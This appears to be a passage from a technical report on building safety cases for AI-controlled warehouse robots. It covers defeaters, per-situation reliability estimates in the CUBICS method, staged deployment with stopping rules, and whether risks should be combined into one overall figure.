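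A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. It may suggest that a claim is false, or that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Arguments in SACE and AMLAS are written in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link claims to the evidence below them. SACE marks points where whoever writes the safety case must justify their confidence in an item, such as the list of hazards. The 2021 version of the notation also lets a reviewer attach a challenge to a claim and mark the claim as defeated.

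A useful record includes the doubt, the claim it threatens, the response, and what remains unresolved. In the warehouse case, a reviewer might write that low sun blinds both the controller and the person detector, which threatens the claim that their errors are independent. The maker adds a laser scanner. Another reviewer points out that the laser may reflect off transparent pallet wrap, so engineers place a dummy behind the wrap 300 times, and the robot detects it every time. These trials bound the miss rate in that situation at 1%, ten times the one in 1,000 assumed earlier. The entry should stay open until the maker runs more trials or keeps wrapped pallets out of the robot's aisles. Deleting it after the successful trials would hide the remaining doubt from the next reviewer.

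*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such doubts keep appearing in safety cases for AI. Developers discover some of a system's abilities only after training, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and an outside supplier may change the underlying model without notice. A robot maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model faces the last problem. It can require a fixed version in its contract and treat any replacement as a new controller.

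Lee and colleagues offer templates for different kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing. Such software could flag claims whose test results are out of date, but people would still have to notice hazards missing from the case. The paper mainly concerns generative AI, and its worked example is a system that evaluates government tenders, so its templates need adapting for robots that can fall on people.

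### Updating the evidence by situation

Field data can strengthen or weaken a safety case after release, but an overall average may conceal a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk. Each estimate has a belief that the component works, a belief that it fails, and an amount of uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

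belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With a neutral starting point, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that finds people and vehicles in driving images. The network found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%) over all conditions, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those foggy conditions, the formula gives an expected success rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with 0.0001 for the pooled figure. An engineer who saw only the 65% would not know that fog needed more data or a restriction on use.

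For a new site, the maker can reweight the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs there, as in the earlier example of wet and dry floors. When the system cannot identify the situation with certainty, CUBICS splits the observation among the possible situations by probability. With an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. If software wrongly labels easy, clear scenes as foggy, the estimate for fog becomes too optimistic, and with only 22 observations, a few wrong labels are enough to shift it.

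The method assumes a nearly constant failure rate within each situation, which would not hold if an unrecorded condition such as pallet wrap affected it. Recording more conditions leaves less data for each situation, since ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations. The expected rate is also less cautious than a confidence bound. After 998 detections without a miss, CUBICS gives an expected miss rate of one in 1,000, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in 1,000. A safety case should therefore report a bound alongside the estimate. Herd and colleagues tested single components and left combining them to later work.

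### Staged deployment

SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the maker needs its own plan for the first months of use. Agility began behind barriers and now aims for shared industrial floors, with shops, hospitals and homes to follow. Its account gives no numerical conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The warehouse maker could set some in advance:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Stop and investigate after |
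|---|---|---|
| Ten robots behind fences, with dummies in the aisles | At most three dangerous errors in 7,750 hours | The fourth dangerous error, or any that the safety functions miss |
| Ten robots among trained staff, at reduced speed | 36,500 hours without a missed error or injury | The first missed error or injury |
| The full fleet of 100 | None; monitoring continues | Any injury, or a second missed error within a year |

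The fenced stage takes 39 days and supports the claim that the controller makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. As in the earlier tests, a controller that only just meets this limit would probably fail, while one with a quarter of that error rate would pass 87% of the time.

The stage among trained staff is too short to confirm that the robots meet the injury target, but it can expose a badly wrong assumption. If a shared cause made the safety functions miss 5% of dangerous errors, ten robots would have an 84% chance of at least one missed error during this stage, and the full fleet would have about 37 missed errors a year. If the shared cause made them miss only 1%, the chance of seeing a missed error during this stage would drop to about 33%.

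The stopping rules rarely interrupt a robot that performs as claimed. At the allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of a missed error among trained staff is 1.8%, and the chance of a second one within a year in the full fleet is about 5%. Missed errors must count even when the worker gets out of the way in time, because otherwise the maker would learn of the problem only after an injury. Trained staff react differently from ordinary workers, so part of the risk appears only in the last stage.

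Changing the rules after an unfavorable result would defeat their purpose, so someone outside the project should control them and have the power to stop the fleet. The rules also need to cover updates. A new gripper may need only its own tests, while a retrained walking controller should return to fenced testing. A stop may apply to one kind of place while work continues elsewhere, as when Waymo withdrew from freeways.

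### One overall number or a mixture of numbers and judgement

Specialists disagree about whether all this evidence should produce a single failure rate. He and colleagues want developers to prove that the whole system's failure rate is below a threshold. Herd and colleagues reply, in effect, that complete statistics for a whole system are usually neither available nor required. In their account, industrial safety cases combine calculated figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. They consider a single statistical model of the whole system fragile, because engineers are likely to get some of its many dependencies wrong.

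In British nuclear practice, as Anderson and Dennis describe it, a guard must meet a numerical failure target. The operator must also provide evidence of good development practice and independent checks, and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must therefore add a cheap and effective safeguard even if the calculated failure rate is already low.

Supporters of an overall risk number reasonably argue that, without one, a reviewer may accept a small risk from broken joints, another from missed errors and a third from falls without noticing that together they exceed the target. Adding up the risks also shows which one should get the next month of testing.

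If the maker adds four allowances, each supported with 95% confidence, it can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four hold. To guarantee 95% overall, it would need 98.75% for each, which makes a test without failures about 46% longer. Some allowances also aren't based on failure counts. No trial can measure the chance that the list of hazardous situations is incomplete, so any figure for it is a judgement, even if an expert expresses it as a percentage.

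It seems better to calculate the total and publish it with the main assumptions and the result if each one fails. For the controller and safety function in the earlier example, the maker would report one injury per million hours if the two err independently, and 11 per million if 1% of the controller's errors share a cause with the safety function's misses. An assessor could then ask for evidence about that 1%.
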